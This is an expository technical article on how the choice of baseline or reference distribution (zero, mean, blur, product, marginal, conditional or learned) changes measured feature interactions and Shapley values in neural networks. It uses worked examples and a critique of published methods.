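# How the choice of baseline and reference distribution changes measured feature interactions in neural networks

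## What is a feature interaction, and why does measuring one require a reference?

A feature interaction is the joint effect of two or more inputs on a model's output, beyond the sum of their separate effects. The inputs, or features, may be the columns of a table, the words of a sentence or the patches of an image. Tsang, Enouen and Liu (2021), in *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction*, give the phrase "not good" as a simple example. A network that scores the sentiment of a review has to combine the two words, because "good" on its own is positive.

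Tsang and colleagues trace the idea of an interaction to the nineteenth-century field trials of John Lawes and Joseph Gilbert at Rothamsted, which covered every combination of the treatments under study. In the 1920s the statistician Ronald Fisher argued that only such designs give any information about interactions. An agronomist who wants to know whether two fertilisers interact can leave one plot without the first, another without the second and a third without either. A trained network, however, usually accepts only complete inputs, so measuring its output without a feature requires putting something in that feature's place. This substitute is the reference, and the measured interaction depends on it.

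### Additivity and the four-term difference

Take a network $f$ with two inputs. It is additive if one can write

$$f(x_1, x_2) = c + g_1(x_1) + g_2(x_2)$$

for some constant $c$ and some functions $g_1$ and $g_2$ of one input each. The two functions may be as curved as one likes, since additivity restricts only the way the inputs combine. So $x_1^2 + \sin(x_2)$ is additive, while $x_1 x_2$ and $\sin(x_1 + x_2)$ are not.

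Now let $F_{12}$ be the output when both inputs are present, $F_1$ and $F_2$ the output when only the first or only the second is present, and $F_0$ the output when both are absent. Bringing in input 1 while input 2 is absent changes the output by $F_1 - F_0$. Bringing it in while input 2 is present changes the output by $F_{12} - F_2$. If the network is additive and an absent input simply takes some fixed value, these two changes are equal, because the part of the output that depends on input 2 cancels out of each. The gap between them therefore measures the departure from additivity:

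$$(F_{12} - F_2) - (F_1 - F_0) = F_{12} - F_1 - F_2 + F_0.$$

This is the four-term difference. It treats the two inputs alike, so it makes no difference which of them enters first.

Grabisch and Labreuche (2007), in *Derivative of functions over lattices*, arrive at the same expression from decision theory, where the inputs are criteria that an option may or may not satisfy. Their two extreme cases show what the sign means. If an option is acceptable only when it meets both criteria, the difference is $1 - 0 - 0 + 0 = 1$, and the criteria are complementary. If meeting either one is enough, the difference is $1 - 1 - 1 + 0 = -1$, and they are substitutes. This calculation assumes that each criterion has two levels, "unacceptable" and "totally satisfying". When Grabisch and Labreuche add a neutral level between them, the same pair of criteria has four interaction values, one for each way of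 choosing two adjacent levels on each scale, so the interaction depends on the choice of levels as well as the criteria.

A two-input network can compute only $F_{12}$ directly. The other three terms each have at least one absent input, so they need a rule for what the network receives in its place. With more than two inputs, $F_{12}$ also needs this rule, because it is the output when every input except 1 and 2 is absent.

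### Four rules for absent inputs

Let the network $f$ have $d$ inputs, and let $S$ be the set of inputs that keep their values. The masked model $F_S(x)$ is the network's output when the reference replaces the inputs outside $S$. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) identifies 26 explanation methods that use some version of this construction, and it gives two conditions the construction has to satisfy. $F_S(x)$ may depend on $x$ only through the inputs in $S$, and it should equal $f(x)$ when every input is present. Several image methods violate the first condition because they "remove" a region by blurring it. A blurred mountain is still recognizable, so the output still depends on the removed pixels.

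Most rules in use fall into four types. In the table, $x_S$ stands for the values that are kept, $b$ for a fixed input, $X_{-S}$ for random values of the absent inputs, and $p$ for the data distribution.

| Reference | Masked model $F_S(x)$ | Distribution of the absent inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | $f(x_S, b_{-S})$ | none; each takes its value in $b$ |
| Product | $\mathbb{E}[f(x_S, X_{-S})]$ | $\prod_{i \notin S} p(x_i)$ |
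| Marginal | $\mathbb{E}[f(x_S, X_{-S})]$ | $p(x_{-S})$ |
| Conditional | $\mathbb{E}[f(x_S, X_{-S})]$ | $p(x_{-S} \mid x_S)$ |

Suppose a network predicts a medical outcome from height, weight and age, and we want its output for a man of 190 cm with weight and age absent. A baseline reference might fill in the average weight and the average age. A product reference takes the weight of one random patient and the age of another, and averages the output over many such draws. A marginal reference takes both values from the same random patient, so weight and age keep the relationship they have in the data, but they may not be typical of someone 190 cm tall. A conditional reference takes both values from a random patient who is 190 cm tall. The product and marginal references are equivalent when only one input is absent, and the product, marginal and conditional references are all equivalent if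 the inputs are statistically independent.

All four references are in use, sometimes under the same name. Occlusion, an early method for image networks, uses a baseline of zero for the hidden pixels. Quantitative Input Influence uses the product reference. SHAP, a widely used method for explaining single predictions, has a conditional definition, but Covert and colleagues point out that its software computes the marginal version by default. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2020) uses several baselines, including a vector of zeros in place of a word's numerical representation, an out-of-vocabulary word, and a feature's average over the training data. This variety is partly due to convenience. A baseline needs one run of the network per masked input and the product and marginal references need a batch of runs, whereas the conditional reference requires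 an estimate of how the absent inputs depend on the present ones. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) describes the procedures for estimating it as more complex and error-prone.

A two-variable example shows that the choice of baseline matters. Let $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$, and suppose we measure the interaction at the input $(1, 1)$ with two different baselines.

| Baseline | $F_{12}$ | $F_1$ | $F_2$ | $F_0$ | Four-term difference |
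|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(0, 0)$ | $f(1,1) = 1$ | $f(1,0) = 0$ | $f(0,1) = 0$ | $f(0,0) = 0$ | 1 |
| $(1, 0)$ | $f(1,1) = 1$ | $f(1,0) = 0$ | $f(1,1) = 1$ | $f(1,0) = 0$ | 0 |

Both rows use the same function and input, and both calculations are correct. For this function, the four-term difference is $(x_1 - b_1)(x_2 - b_2)$, the product of the inputs' distances from their baseline values. In the second row, $x_1$ equals its baseline value, so "removing" it changes nothing and the measured interaction is zero. Mase, Owen and Seiler (2019), in *Explaining black box decisions by Shapley cohort refinement*, state the general rule that, with a baseline reference, an interaction term is zero whenever one of its inputs equals its baseline value.

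### From pairs to larger sets

Three inputs can have a joint effect that no pair of them accounts for. To isolate it, one starts from the output with all three present, subtracts the outputs with two present, adds back the outputs with one present (the previous step subtracted too much) and subtracts the output with none:

$$F_{123} - F_{12} - F_{13} - F_{23} + F_1 + F_2 + F_3 - F_0.$$

The same alternation of signs works for a set $S$ of any size, and gives its pure interaction

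$$m(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S| - |T|} F_T(x),$$

where $|S|$ is the number of inputs in $S$. For a pair this is the four-term difference again. For a single input it is the main effect, $F_i - F_0$, and for the empty set it is just $F_0$.

Added up over all $2^d$ sets, the pure interactions give back the output $f(x)$ exactly. The proof is a matter of counting, and *Learning general sparse additive models from point queries in high dimensions* (2018) carries it out for a baseline of zeros. Pick some set $T$ and ask how often $F_T$ appears in the total. It appears once for every set $S$ that contains $T$, with a plus or a minus sign according to how many further inputs $S$ has. If $T$ leaves out $n$ of the inputs, the signs add up to

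$$\sum_{k=0}^{n} (-1)^k \binom{n}{k} = (1 - 1)^n = 0,$$

unless $n = 0$. Every term cancels except the one with all inputs present, and that one is $f(x)$. Nothing in the argument depends on how the absent inputs got their values, so it holds for all four references. A change of reference can move quantity from one term to another, for instance out of a pair and into a main effect, but it cannot alter the total.

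*Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three inputs, in which $f$ is the sum of the inputs plus two products, $x_1x_2$ and $x_1x_2x_3$. With a baseline of zeros, at the input $(1,1,1)$, each main effect is 1, the pair $\{1,2\}$ and the triple each have a pure interaction of 1, and the other pairs have none. These effects sum to the output, 5. Measuring the pair $\{1,3\}$ with input 2 present throughout gives $F_{123} - F_{12} - F_{23} + F_2 = 5 - 3 - 2 + 1 = 1$, although the pair's pure interaction is 0. This is the full interaction, which also includes every higher-order term that contains the pair. A reported "interaction between inputs 1 and 3" could therefore mean the pure interaction, the full interaction, or one of the indices that average over the cases in between.

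So far $x$ has been one particular input. If it varies instead, each $m(S)$ becomes a function $f_S$ of the inputs in $S$, and the sum becomes a decomposition of the whole network:

$$f(x) = \sum_{S} f_S(x_S).$$

Statisticians call this a functional ANOVA, after Fisher's analysis of variance. Its classical form assumes independent inputs and averages over them, which amounts to using a product reference. In that form, each $f_S$ other than the constant averages to zero, different terms are uncorrelated, and the output variance splits into one share per set. Mase and colleagues also describe the anchored decomposition, an older name for the baseline reference. It plugs in a fixed point instead of averaging, and it needs neither independence nor a probability distribution.

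Without a reference, a function has no unique decomposition into main effects and interactions. The function $x_1 x_2$ can be treated as a pure interaction term or written as $x_2 + (x_1 - 1)x_2$, a main effect of the second input plus an interaction. These are the decompositions for the baselines $(0,0)$ and $(1,0)$ in the example above, and at $(1,1)$ their interaction terms equal 1 and 0, respectively.

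The same formula appears in cooperative game theory, which studies how much of a group's payoff comes from each coalition of players. If the players are the inputs and the payoff of a coalition $S$ is $F_S(x)$, the pure interaction $m(S)$ is called the Harsanyi dividend. Fumagalli and colleagues prove that it equals the functional ANOVA term $f_S$ evaluated at $x$, whichever reference defines the masked model. The Shapley value, the best-known rule for dividing the payoff among players, splits each pure interaction equally among the inputs in it, so input $i$ receives $\sum_{S \ni i} m(S)/|S|$. This sum equals the change in the masked model's output when input $i$ joins the inputs already present, averaged over all orders in which the inputs could be added.

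### Existence, strength at one input, and average strength

*Visualizing Variable Importance and Variable Interaction Effects in Machine Learning Models* (2021) notes that the definition of "interaction" is still disputed. Some of the dispute seems to come from using the word for three different questions: whether the network is non-additive anywhere, how strong an interaction is at a given input, and how strong it is on average over data.

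Testing whether two inputs interact does not require a reference. Tsang and colleagues define inputs 1 and 2 as interacting if $f$ cannot be written as the sum of a function that ignores $x_1$ and a function that ignores $x_2$. When the inputs can vary freely within their ranges, one can check this by picking two values for each of the two inputs, holding everything else fixed, and taking the four-term difference over the corners of the resulting rectangle. The inputs interact if and only if at least one such rectangle gives a nonzero difference. No corner has to represent an "absent" input, so one only needs to specify the domain, the set of inputs over which the claim should hold.

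But whether two inputs interact can depend on the domain. Consider $\max(0, x_1 + x_2)$, which a single ReLU unit, the most common building block of modern networks, might compute. The rectangle with corners at $\pm 1$ gives $2 - 0 - 0 + 0 = 2$, so the inputs interact. If both inputs can only be positive, the function is $x_1 + x_2$ and they do not interact. A popular shortcut is to differentiate the output once by each input and check whether the average square of the result is above zero. This fails for the same function because the mixed derivative of a ReLU unit is zero wherever it exists, so the test detects no interaction even where the rectangle gives a nonzero value. Tsang and colleagues note that the test does not apply to ReLU networks.

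To measure how strong the interaction is at one particular input, a researcher takes that input as one corner of the rectangle and must choose the opposite corner, or a distribution of opposite corners. The function $x_1 x_2$ is non-additive over the whole plane, but its interaction at $(1,1)$ is 0 when the baseline is $(1,0)$. A score of zero at one input is therefore weak evidence that a network treats two features separately, and a researcher can know that two features interact somewhere without knowing how strongly they interact at a given input.

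Strength on average over data needs the reference as well, plus a distribution of inputs to average over. It also needs squares or absolute values, because positive and negative interactions can cancel; in the classical ANOVA the signed terms always average to exactly zero. A standard example is the H-statistic of Friedman and Popescu (2008), in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*. It starts from partial dependence functions, which are masked models under the marginal reference, and shifts each so that its average is zero. In the form that *Supervised Machine Learning Techniques* (2020) gives,

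$$H_{jk}^2 = \frac{\sum_i \left[ F_{jk}(x^{(i)}) - F_j(x^{(i)}) - F_k(x^{(i)}) \right]^2}{\sum_i F_{jk}(x^{(i)})^2},$$

where $i$ runs over the data points. The numerator collects the part of the pair's joint effect that the two separate effects leave over, and the denominator scales it by the joint effect as a whole.

For $x_1 x_2$ with independent inputs of variance 1, $H^2$ depends on the input means. If both means are 0, the masked model with one input absent is constant, so all of the joint effect counts as interaction and $H^2 = 1$. If both means are 3, each input has a large main effect because it is multiplied by an input that averages 3, and $H^2$ drops to $1/19$ (about 0.05). The interaction term has the same variance in both cases, but the main effects account for a larger share of the output's variance under the second reference.

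## How does the choice of a baseline value change the measured interaction?

Moving the baseline can change the size of a measured interaction, reverse its sign or make it disappear. The effect depends on the shape of the function. In a product of inputs, the interaction changes smoothly with the baseline, while in a ReLU unit it depends on which side of the kink the baseline is on.

### Products and ReLU units

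Let $f = w(x_p - d_p)(x_q - d_q)$, where $w$, $d_p$ and $d_q$ are constants. With a baseline $(b_p, b_q)$, keeping input $p$ and removing input $q$ gives $F_p = w(x_p - d_p)(b_q - d_q)$, and the other outputs follow the same pattern. The four-term difference then factorises:

$$w\big[(x_p - d_p) - (b_p - d_p)\big]\big[(x_q - d_q) - (b_q - d_q)\big] = w(x_p - b_p)(x_q - b_q).$$

The constants $d_p$ and $d_q$ cancel out of the interaction but affect the rest of the decomposition. The constant term is $w(b_p - d_p)(b_q - d_q)$, and the main effects are $w(x_p - b_p)(b_q - d_q)$ and $w(b_p - d_p)(x_q - b_q)$.

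*Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values* (Ren, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) uses the input $(3, 4)$ with $d = (2, 3)$ as an example, so the output is $w$. The first two rows below use baselines from the paper, and the third adds a baseline that is above the input in one coordinate and below it in the other.

| Baseline | Constant | Main effect of $p$ | Main effect of $q$ | Interaction | Sum |
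|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(2, 3)$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | $w$ | $w$ |
| $(1, 1)$ | $2w$ | $-4w$ | $-3w$ | $6w$ | $w$ |
| $(4, 1)$ | $-4w$ | $2w$ | $6w$ | $-3w$ | $w$ |

With the baseline $(2,3)$, the whole output is a single interaction. With $(1,1)$, the interaction is six times as large and the other three terms offset most of it. With $(4,1)$, the interaction is negative. The Shapley values also change, from $w/2$ for each input with $(2,3)$ to $-w$ for input $p$ and $0$ for input $q$ with $(1,1)$.

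Changing the baseline can also change the ranking of feature pairs. For $x_1x_2 + x_3x_4$ at the input $(3,3,2,2)$, a baseline of zeros gives interactions of 9 for $(x_1, x_2)$ and 4 for $(x_3, x_4)$. The baseline $(2,2,0,0)$ gives 1 and 4, which reverses the ranking.

Methods based on derivatives depend on the baseline in the same way. *Distributing Synergy Functions* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) describes one such method, Integrated Hessians, which takes a weighted integral of the network's mixed derivative between the baseline and the input and multiplies it by $(x_p - b_p)(x_q - b_q)$. For the product above, the result is exactly half of the four-term difference, whatever the baseline.

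A ReLU unit behaves differently. Take $\max(0, x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ at the input $(1,1)$, where the output is 1.

| Baseline | $F_{12}$ | $F_1$ | $F_2$ | $F_0$ | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(0, 0)$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| $(0.25, 0.25)$ | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
| $(0.5, 0.5)$ | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| $(-1, 2)$ | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | $-1$ |

The unit outputs zero below the line $x_1 + x_2 = 1$ and rises linearly above it. With the zero baseline, only the point with both inputs present lies above this line, so all of the output counts as interaction. With the baseline $(0.5, 0.5)$, the baseline point lies on the line and the other three points lie above it. The unit is linear over that region, so each input adds 0.5 whether or not the other is present, and the interaction is zero.

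If both inputs have nonzero weights and differ from their baseline values, the interaction of a single ReLU unit is nonzero exactly when at least one of the four points lies strictly on each side of the kink. A ReLU network is made of many linear pieces, so its interaction is exactly zero whenever all four points fall within one piece. Measured interactions therefore tend to be few when the baseline is close to the input. With a distant baseline, the points usually span more kinks, and a reference that averages over data mixes the two cases.

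### What zero, mean and blur baselines compare

Zero and mean baselines explain the same prediction relative to different reference points. *High Dimensional Model Explanations* (Patel, Strobel and Zick, 2020) gives the example of a loan application. An all-zero baseline compares the applicant with someone who has no money in the bank, while a mean baseline compares the applicant's income with the population average.

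Another of their examples shows how this affects an interaction. A model refuses a loan to an applicant with an income of 20,000 and debts of 90,000, and changing only one of the two would not reverse the decision. If 1 stands for a refusal and 0 for an approval, then $F_{12} = F_1 = F_2 = 1$. If someone with average income and average debt would get the loan, the mean baseline has $F_0 = 0$ and the interaction is $1 - 1 - 1 + 0 = -1$, which makes low income and high debt substitutes. But the model might well refuse someone with no income and no debt. The zero baseline would then have $F_0 = 1$, and the interaction would be 0.

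A zero baseline also depends on the units of measurement. A temperature of 20°C is 20 Celsius degrees above 0°C, but about 38 Celsius degrees above 0°F. If the network multiplies temperature by another input, switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit nearly doubles the measured interaction, even if someone adjusts the network's weights to keep its predictions the same. Standardising the data to mean zero makes the zero and mean baselines identical.

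A blur baseline replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings, so $x_i - b_i$ is the contrast between the pixel and its neighbourhood. Two pixels in a smooth patch of sky almost equal their baseline values, so they will show almost no interaction, even if the network relies heavily on the colour of the sky. Blurring can also leave a region partly recognisable. Ren and colleagues give the example of a network that recognises a bird's head from the forehead, eyes and beak together. If blurring only partly hides the forehead, some of the score for the head remains, and the calculation assigns it to an interaction between the eyes and the beak.

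### How one high-order term becomes many

The order of a pure interaction is the number of inputs in it. In the bird example, a poor baseline turns part of a third-order interaction into a second-order one. Ren and colleagues prove a general version of this for a product over a set of inputs $S$,

$$f = w\prod_{j \in S}(x_j - d_j).$$

They call $d_j$ the correct baseline value of input $j$, because setting any input $j$ to $d_j$ makes the whole product zero. If all the baseline values are correct, the only nonzero pure interaction is the one that contains every input in $S$. With $m'$ incorrect baseline values, the same function breaks up into as many as $2^{m'}$ pure interactions (Theorem 3). There are $\binom{m'}{k - |S| + m'}$ of order $k$, and none of order below $|S| - m'$ (Theorem 4).

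Both results follow from splitting each factor in two:

$$x_j - d_j = (x_j - b_j) + (b_j - d_j).$$

The first part of each factor contains the input and is zero when the input is absent. The second part is a constant, which is zero if the baseline value is correct. Expanding the product gives terms that each take one part from every factor. An input with a correct baseline value appears in every nonzero term because only its first part is nonzero. Each of the $m'$ inputs with incorrect values can appear or not, which gives $2^{m'}$ combinations. A term of order $k$ contains all $|S| - m'$ inputs with correct values and $k - |S| + m'$ of the others, which gives the count in Theorem 4. Only one term has the full order $|S|$.

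Ren and colleagues use $x_1x_2x_3x_4x_5$ as a test case, with zeros as the correct baseline. For the input where every value is 1, the table gives the number of terms at each order, with their combined size in brackets. Any incorrect baseline value is 0.5.

| Order | All values correct | Two incorrect | All five incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | none | 1 (0.03) |
| 1 | none | none | 5 (0.16) |
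| 2 | none | none | 10 (0.31) |
| 3 | none | 1 (0.25) | 10 (0.31) |
| 4 | none | 2 (0.50) | 5 (0.16) |
| 5 | 1 (1.00) | 1 (0.25) | 1 (0.03) |

With all five baseline values at 0.5, the fifth-order interaction falls from the whole output to about 3% of it, and pairs and triples account for most of the rest. Counting the terms overstates the effect of small errors in the baseline. With all five values at 0.01, there are still 32 terms, but the fifth-order term accounts for about 95% of the output.

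### Claims about which interaction orders networks prefer

If the baseline can move output from one order to another, a claim that networks encode simple or complex interactions more strongly needs checking against more than one baseline. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), for example, report in *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks* that image, text, point-cloud and tabular models encode low-order and high-order interactions strongly and middle-order ones weakly.

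They use "order" differently from Ren and colleagues. They always measure the interaction of a pair, and the order $m$ is the number of other inputs present. For each $m$, they average the pair's four-term difference over all contexts of that size, take the absolute value, and average over pairs and data points. The resulting curve is U-shaped, high when fewer than a tenth or more than nine tenths of the inputs are present and lowest at around half.

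Deng and colleagues typically replace absent inputs with the empirical mean of each variable. The comparisons in the main article vary the architecture, the dataset and the stage of training, but not the baseline, so they don't show how much the curve would change with a different one. The measured interaction can depend very strongly on the baseline. For example, if a function multiplies ten inputs that all equal 1, and absent inputs are set to a common baseline value $b$, each pair has an interaction of $(1-b)^2 b^{8-m}$ when $m$ other inputs are present.

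| Baseline value | No other inputs present | Four present | All eight present |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.016 | 0.25 |
| $-1$ | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 256 | 16 | 1 |

The function and the input are the same in every row, but the function's interactions appear to be purely high-order, equally strong at all orders, or mainly low-order. The example shows that an order profile depends on both the network and the baseline. It doesn't explain the curve that Deng and colleagues found, because none of the rows is U-shaped.

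Deng and colleagues' theoretical explanation makes little use of the baseline. In a network with $n$ inputs, each pair has $\binom{n-2}{m}$ contexts of size $m$, and this number is largest when $m$ is about half of $n-2$. They assume that the training gradients for different contexts average to zero and have the same variance at every order. The gradients then cancel most at the orders with the most contexts, which makes middle-order interactions the hardest to learn. But in the last row of the table, the interaction varies by a factor of 256 between orders, so the equal-variance assumption may not hold for every baseline.

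The same cancellation can affect the measurement. If the network's outputs on masked inputs were independent random numbers, a pair's four-term differences would have random signs, and their average over $N$ contexts would shrink roughly as $1/\sqrt{N}$. This would produce a U-shaped curve without any learning. Taking absolute values before averaging over contexts, and repeating the measurement with another baseline, would help separate these explanations.

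### Learning a baseline from the network

Ren and colleagues choose the baseline that gives the simplest decomposition. Ideally, they would minimise the total number of pure interactions above some threshold across the data, but $n$ inputs have $2^n$ subsets, so this takes too much computation. By Theorem 4, incorrect baseline values break high-order terms into low-order ones, so they instead look for baseline values that make the low-order terms small.

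In practice, Ren and colleagues penalise the change in output when input $i$ joins a set of $m$ others. This change is the sum of the pure interactions that contain $i$ and any subset of those $m$ inputs, so for small $m$ it includes only low-order terms. The penalty covers sets of up to 20% of the inputs for images and 50% for tables. Gradient descent adjusts the baseline values while the network stays fixed. They report that this took about an hour for a small network on census income data and almost four hours for a 20-layer image network. Starting from zeros or from means led to similar baselines, except in a few dimensions with several local minima.

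To compare baselines, they took 20 images of handwritten digits from MNIST and 20 small colour photographs from CIFAR-10, divided each image into an 8 × 8 grid and masked randomly chosen cells. A good mask should remove the interactions that involve the hidden cells without creating new ones. Their measure is the ratio

$$R = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{\sum_S |m'(S)| - \sum_S |m_{\text{noise}}(S)|}{\sum_S |m(S)|}\right],$$

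where $m(S)$ is a pure interaction in the original image, $m'(S)$ is one in the masked image, and $m_{\text{noise}}(S)$ is one in an image of white noise. The noise term allows for the weak interactions that any input produces. In a separate check, pure interactions in a normal image had an average strength of 5.53, compared with 0.23 in white noise. A lower $R$ is better.

| Mask | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
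|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.17 | 0.66 |
| Mean | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Blur | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| Conditional reference | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Learned baseline | 0.22 | 0.12 |

Zero is the worst choice on MNIST and mean is the worst on CIFAR-10, so the experiment gives no general reason to prefer either. Ren and colleagues suggest that zero baselines add black dots to the image and mean baselines add grey ones, which the network may treat as new edges. This explanation seems less convincing for MNIST, where the background is normally black and a black patch should be hard to see. The experiment used 20 images per dataset, so the smaller gaps between methods are weak evidence.

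The ratio of 1.17 also implies either that the masking and measuring baselines differed or that the estimates were inaccurate. By the rule from Mase and colleagues, masking an input with its baseline value removes every pure interaction that contains it and leaves the others unchanged. If the same baseline is used for masking and measuring, the masked image therefore cannot have a larger total than the original. Inaccuracy is possible because 64 cells have $2^{64}$ subsets, too many to add up. The formula for $R$ does not specify the measuring baseline, so $R$ seems to depend on a second baseline choice in addition to the one it is meant to evaluate.

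The learned baseline has the lowest ratio on both datasets, partly because its training procedure makes low-order interactions small and $R$ adds up the interactions that remain. The low ratio shows that the optimisation works, but it is weaker evidence that the learned values represent absence.

### Is the sparsest explanation the true one?

Ren and colleagues justify the method by appeal to Occam's razor: the decomposition with the fewest terms may reveal the essence of the network's logic. This principle also determines the correct answers in some of their tests. One of their functions is

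$$3.2x_1x_2 + 1.5x_3(x_4 - 1) = 3.2x_1x_2 + 1.5x_3x_4 - 1.5x_3.$$

The left side suggests two interactions and a baseline value of 1 for $x_4$, while the right side suggests two interactions, a main effect, and a baseline value of 0. Ren and colleagues acknowledge both readings and treat the first as the true one because it has fewer terms. On a set of such functions, 100% of the Shapley values computed with their learned baselines are correct, compared with 83% for zero baselines and 73% for mean baselines. These results show that the method finds the answers selected by the preference for fewer terms.

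In one case, it is less clear that the other baselines are wrong. The function contains the term $-1.98x_6(x_4 - 0.94)$, and both inputs equal 1. With a baseline value of 0.94 for $x_4$, the Shapley value of $x_6$ is $-0.06$. With baseline values of zero, it is $+0.87$. Ren and colleagues consider the positive value wrong because the coefficient is negative. But when $x_4$ is 0, raising $x_6$ from 0 to 1 increases the output by 1.86. The inputs in this dataset are all 0 or 1, so $x_4$ never takes the value 0.94.

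Their other tests depend less on the method but are still restricted. On 100 random functions, the learned baselines were closer to the correct value than to the alternative for about 98% of the inputs. On a set of more complicated functions by Tsang and colleagues, the figure was about 90%, but Ren and colleagues could determine a correct value for only 61 of the 92 inputs. They left out inputs that belong to several interactions with conflicting correct values. Such conflicts may be the usual case in a real network, where most inputs contribute to many interactions.

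They give an example of such a conflict themselves:

$$(a - 0.5)(b - 3)(c + 2) + (a + 0.5)(d - 3)(e + 2) + f.$$

If the baseline value for $a$ is 0.5, the first product is zero when $a$ is absent, which leaves an interaction between $d$ and $e$. If the baseline is $-0.5$, the second product is zero instead, which leaves an interaction between $b$ and $c$. Both baselines give the same number of terms, so we cannot use simplicity to decide which pair interacts when $a$ is absent.

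Choosing a baseline only for the simplicity of the resulting decomposition can also select a useless one. If the baseline equals the input, any network's decomposition is a single constant term. Using one baseline for many inputs generally prevents this, but a milder form of the problem can remain. In a linear network, changing input $i$ from its baseline value $b_i$ to its actual value $x_i$ changes the output by $w_i(x_i - b_i)$, whatever the other inputs are. The average absolute change is smallest when $b_i$ is the median of $x_i$ in the data. The median may be a reasonable baseline, but here it depends only on the data and not on how the network represents a missing input.

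The ReLU unit from earlier has the same ambiguity. At the input $(1,1)$, the baseline $(0,0)$ gives a single interaction of size 1, while the baseline $(0,1)$ gives a single main effect of size 1 for the first input. Each decomposition has one nonzero term, so sparsity can't decide between them. A preference for high-order terms would select the interaction, but only by assuming the conclusion. A sparse decomposition is still useful as a compact description of the network. The argument from Occam's razor would be stronger if the same baseline also predicted something not used to choose it, such as the network's response to new changes in the input.

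### Decompositions anchored at a cut point

Statisticians face the same choice in the anchored decomposition, where they call the baseline the anchor, or cut point. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn show that, under modest assumptions, the decomposition is unique for a given baseline, and note that the appropriate baseline generally depends on the data.

An anchored decomposition can serve as an approximation: one keeps the constant, the main effects and perhaps the pairs, and drops everything else. A good anchor then makes the dropped terms small. For the two-input product at the start, dropping the interaction causes an error of $w(x_p - b_p)(x_q - b_q)$. If the inputs are independent with means $\mu$ and variances $\sigma^2$, the mean squared error is

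$$w^2\big[\sigma_p^2 + (\mu_p - b_p)^2\big]\big[\sigma_q^2 + (\mu_q - b_q)^2\big].$$

The error is smallest when the baseline is at the mean. With means of 3 and variances of 1, a baseline of zero gives an error 100 times as large as a baseline at the mean.

But the mean is not always the best anchor. For $x_1^2x_2^2$ with independent standard normal inputs, anchoring at the mean $(0,0)$ makes both main effects zero, and the additive approximation has a mean squared error of 9. Anchoring at $(1,1)$ reduces the error to 4. For a product of two functions $g_1(x_1)g_2(x_2)$, the best anchor is a point where each function equals its average value. Here $x^2$ has an average of 1, so $(1,1)$ is such a point. No anchor can do better than the classical functional ANOVA, because its main effects give the best additive approximation in mean squared error when the inputs are independent.

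The approximation criterion favors an anchor that makes the high-order terms small, whereas Ren and colleagues look for a baseline that makes the low-order terms small. For $w(x_p - d_p)(x_q - d_q)$, the approximation criterion gives the means of the data, while their method gives $(d_p, d_q)$, which may be far from any data point.

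## What changes when absent inputs are averaged over data?

Averaging absent inputs over the data avoids choosing a single baseline. The measured interaction then depends on the data distribution, especially on how strongly the inputs are correlated.

### One ReLU unit under three references

Consider the earlier unit $\max(0, x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ at the input $(1,1)$. Suppose that in the data both inputs are binary, each equals 1 half the time, and their correlation is $r$. Then $(1,1)$ and $(0,0)$ each have probability $(1+r)/4$, and $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ each have probability $(1-r)/4$. The unit outputs 1 for $(1,1)$ and 0 for the other three, so it computes a logical AND on this data.

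With both inputs present, $F_{12} = 1$ under every reference. The other three terms differ.

Under the product reference, removing input 2 means drawing $x_2$ at random. The draw is 1 with probability $1/2$, so $F_1 = 1/2$, and $F_2 = 1/2$ by symmetry. With both inputs absent, two independent draws are both 1 with probability $1/4$, so $F_0 = 1/4$. The interaction is $1 - 1/2 - 1/2 + 1/4 = 1/4$.

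The marginal reference gives the same $F_1$ and $F_2$, because only one input is absent in each. When both are absent, their values come from the same row of data, so $F_0 = (1+r)/4$ and the interaction is also $(1+r)/4$.

The conditional reference draws $x_2$ only from rows in which $x_1 = 1$. In a fraction $(1+r)/2$ of those rows $x_2$ is also 1, so $F_1 = F_2 = (1+r)/2$. $F_0$ is again $(1+r)/4$. The interaction is

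$$1 - (1+r) + \frac{1+r}{4} = \frac{1-3r}{4}.$$

| Reference | Interaction | $r = 0$ | $r = 1/3$ | $r = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | $1/4$ | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Marginal | $(1+r)/4$ | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Conditional | $(1-3r)/4$ | 0.25 | 0 | $-0.50$ |

At $r = 0$ the three references agree, as they always do for independent inputs. As $r$ rises to 1, the marginal interaction doubles, while the conditional one falls to zero at $r = 1/3$ and then becomes negative. At $r = 1$ the two inputs are always equal, so knowing that $x_1 = 1$ is enough to predict an output of 1. The inputs are then substitutes under the conditional reference, because the second adds no information. The marginal reference ignores the dependence between them, so predicting an output of 1 requires knowing that both are 1, which makes them complements.

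The marginal reference measures how the output changes when someone sets an input to a value, while the conditional reference measures how much one can infer about the output from an input's value, including what one can infer through the other input. One analyst could therefore report that a unit's two inputs reinforce each other and another that they are redundant, and both would be right.

The marginal result is also the average of the results for each baseline separately. *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (Herren, Hahn and Alcantara, 2026) shows this for Shapley values, and it also holds for pure interactions because each one adds and subtracts masked outputs with fixed signs. For the ReLU unit, the baseline $(0,0)$ gives an interaction of 1. The other three possible baselines give 0 because each matches the input in at least one coordinate. The average is therefore the probability of drawing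 $(0,0)$, which is $1/4$ with independent draws and $(1+r)/4$ with rows of data. The conditional reference is not an average of this kind because it uses different rows for different terms, so it can produce a negative value even when no single baseline in the data does.

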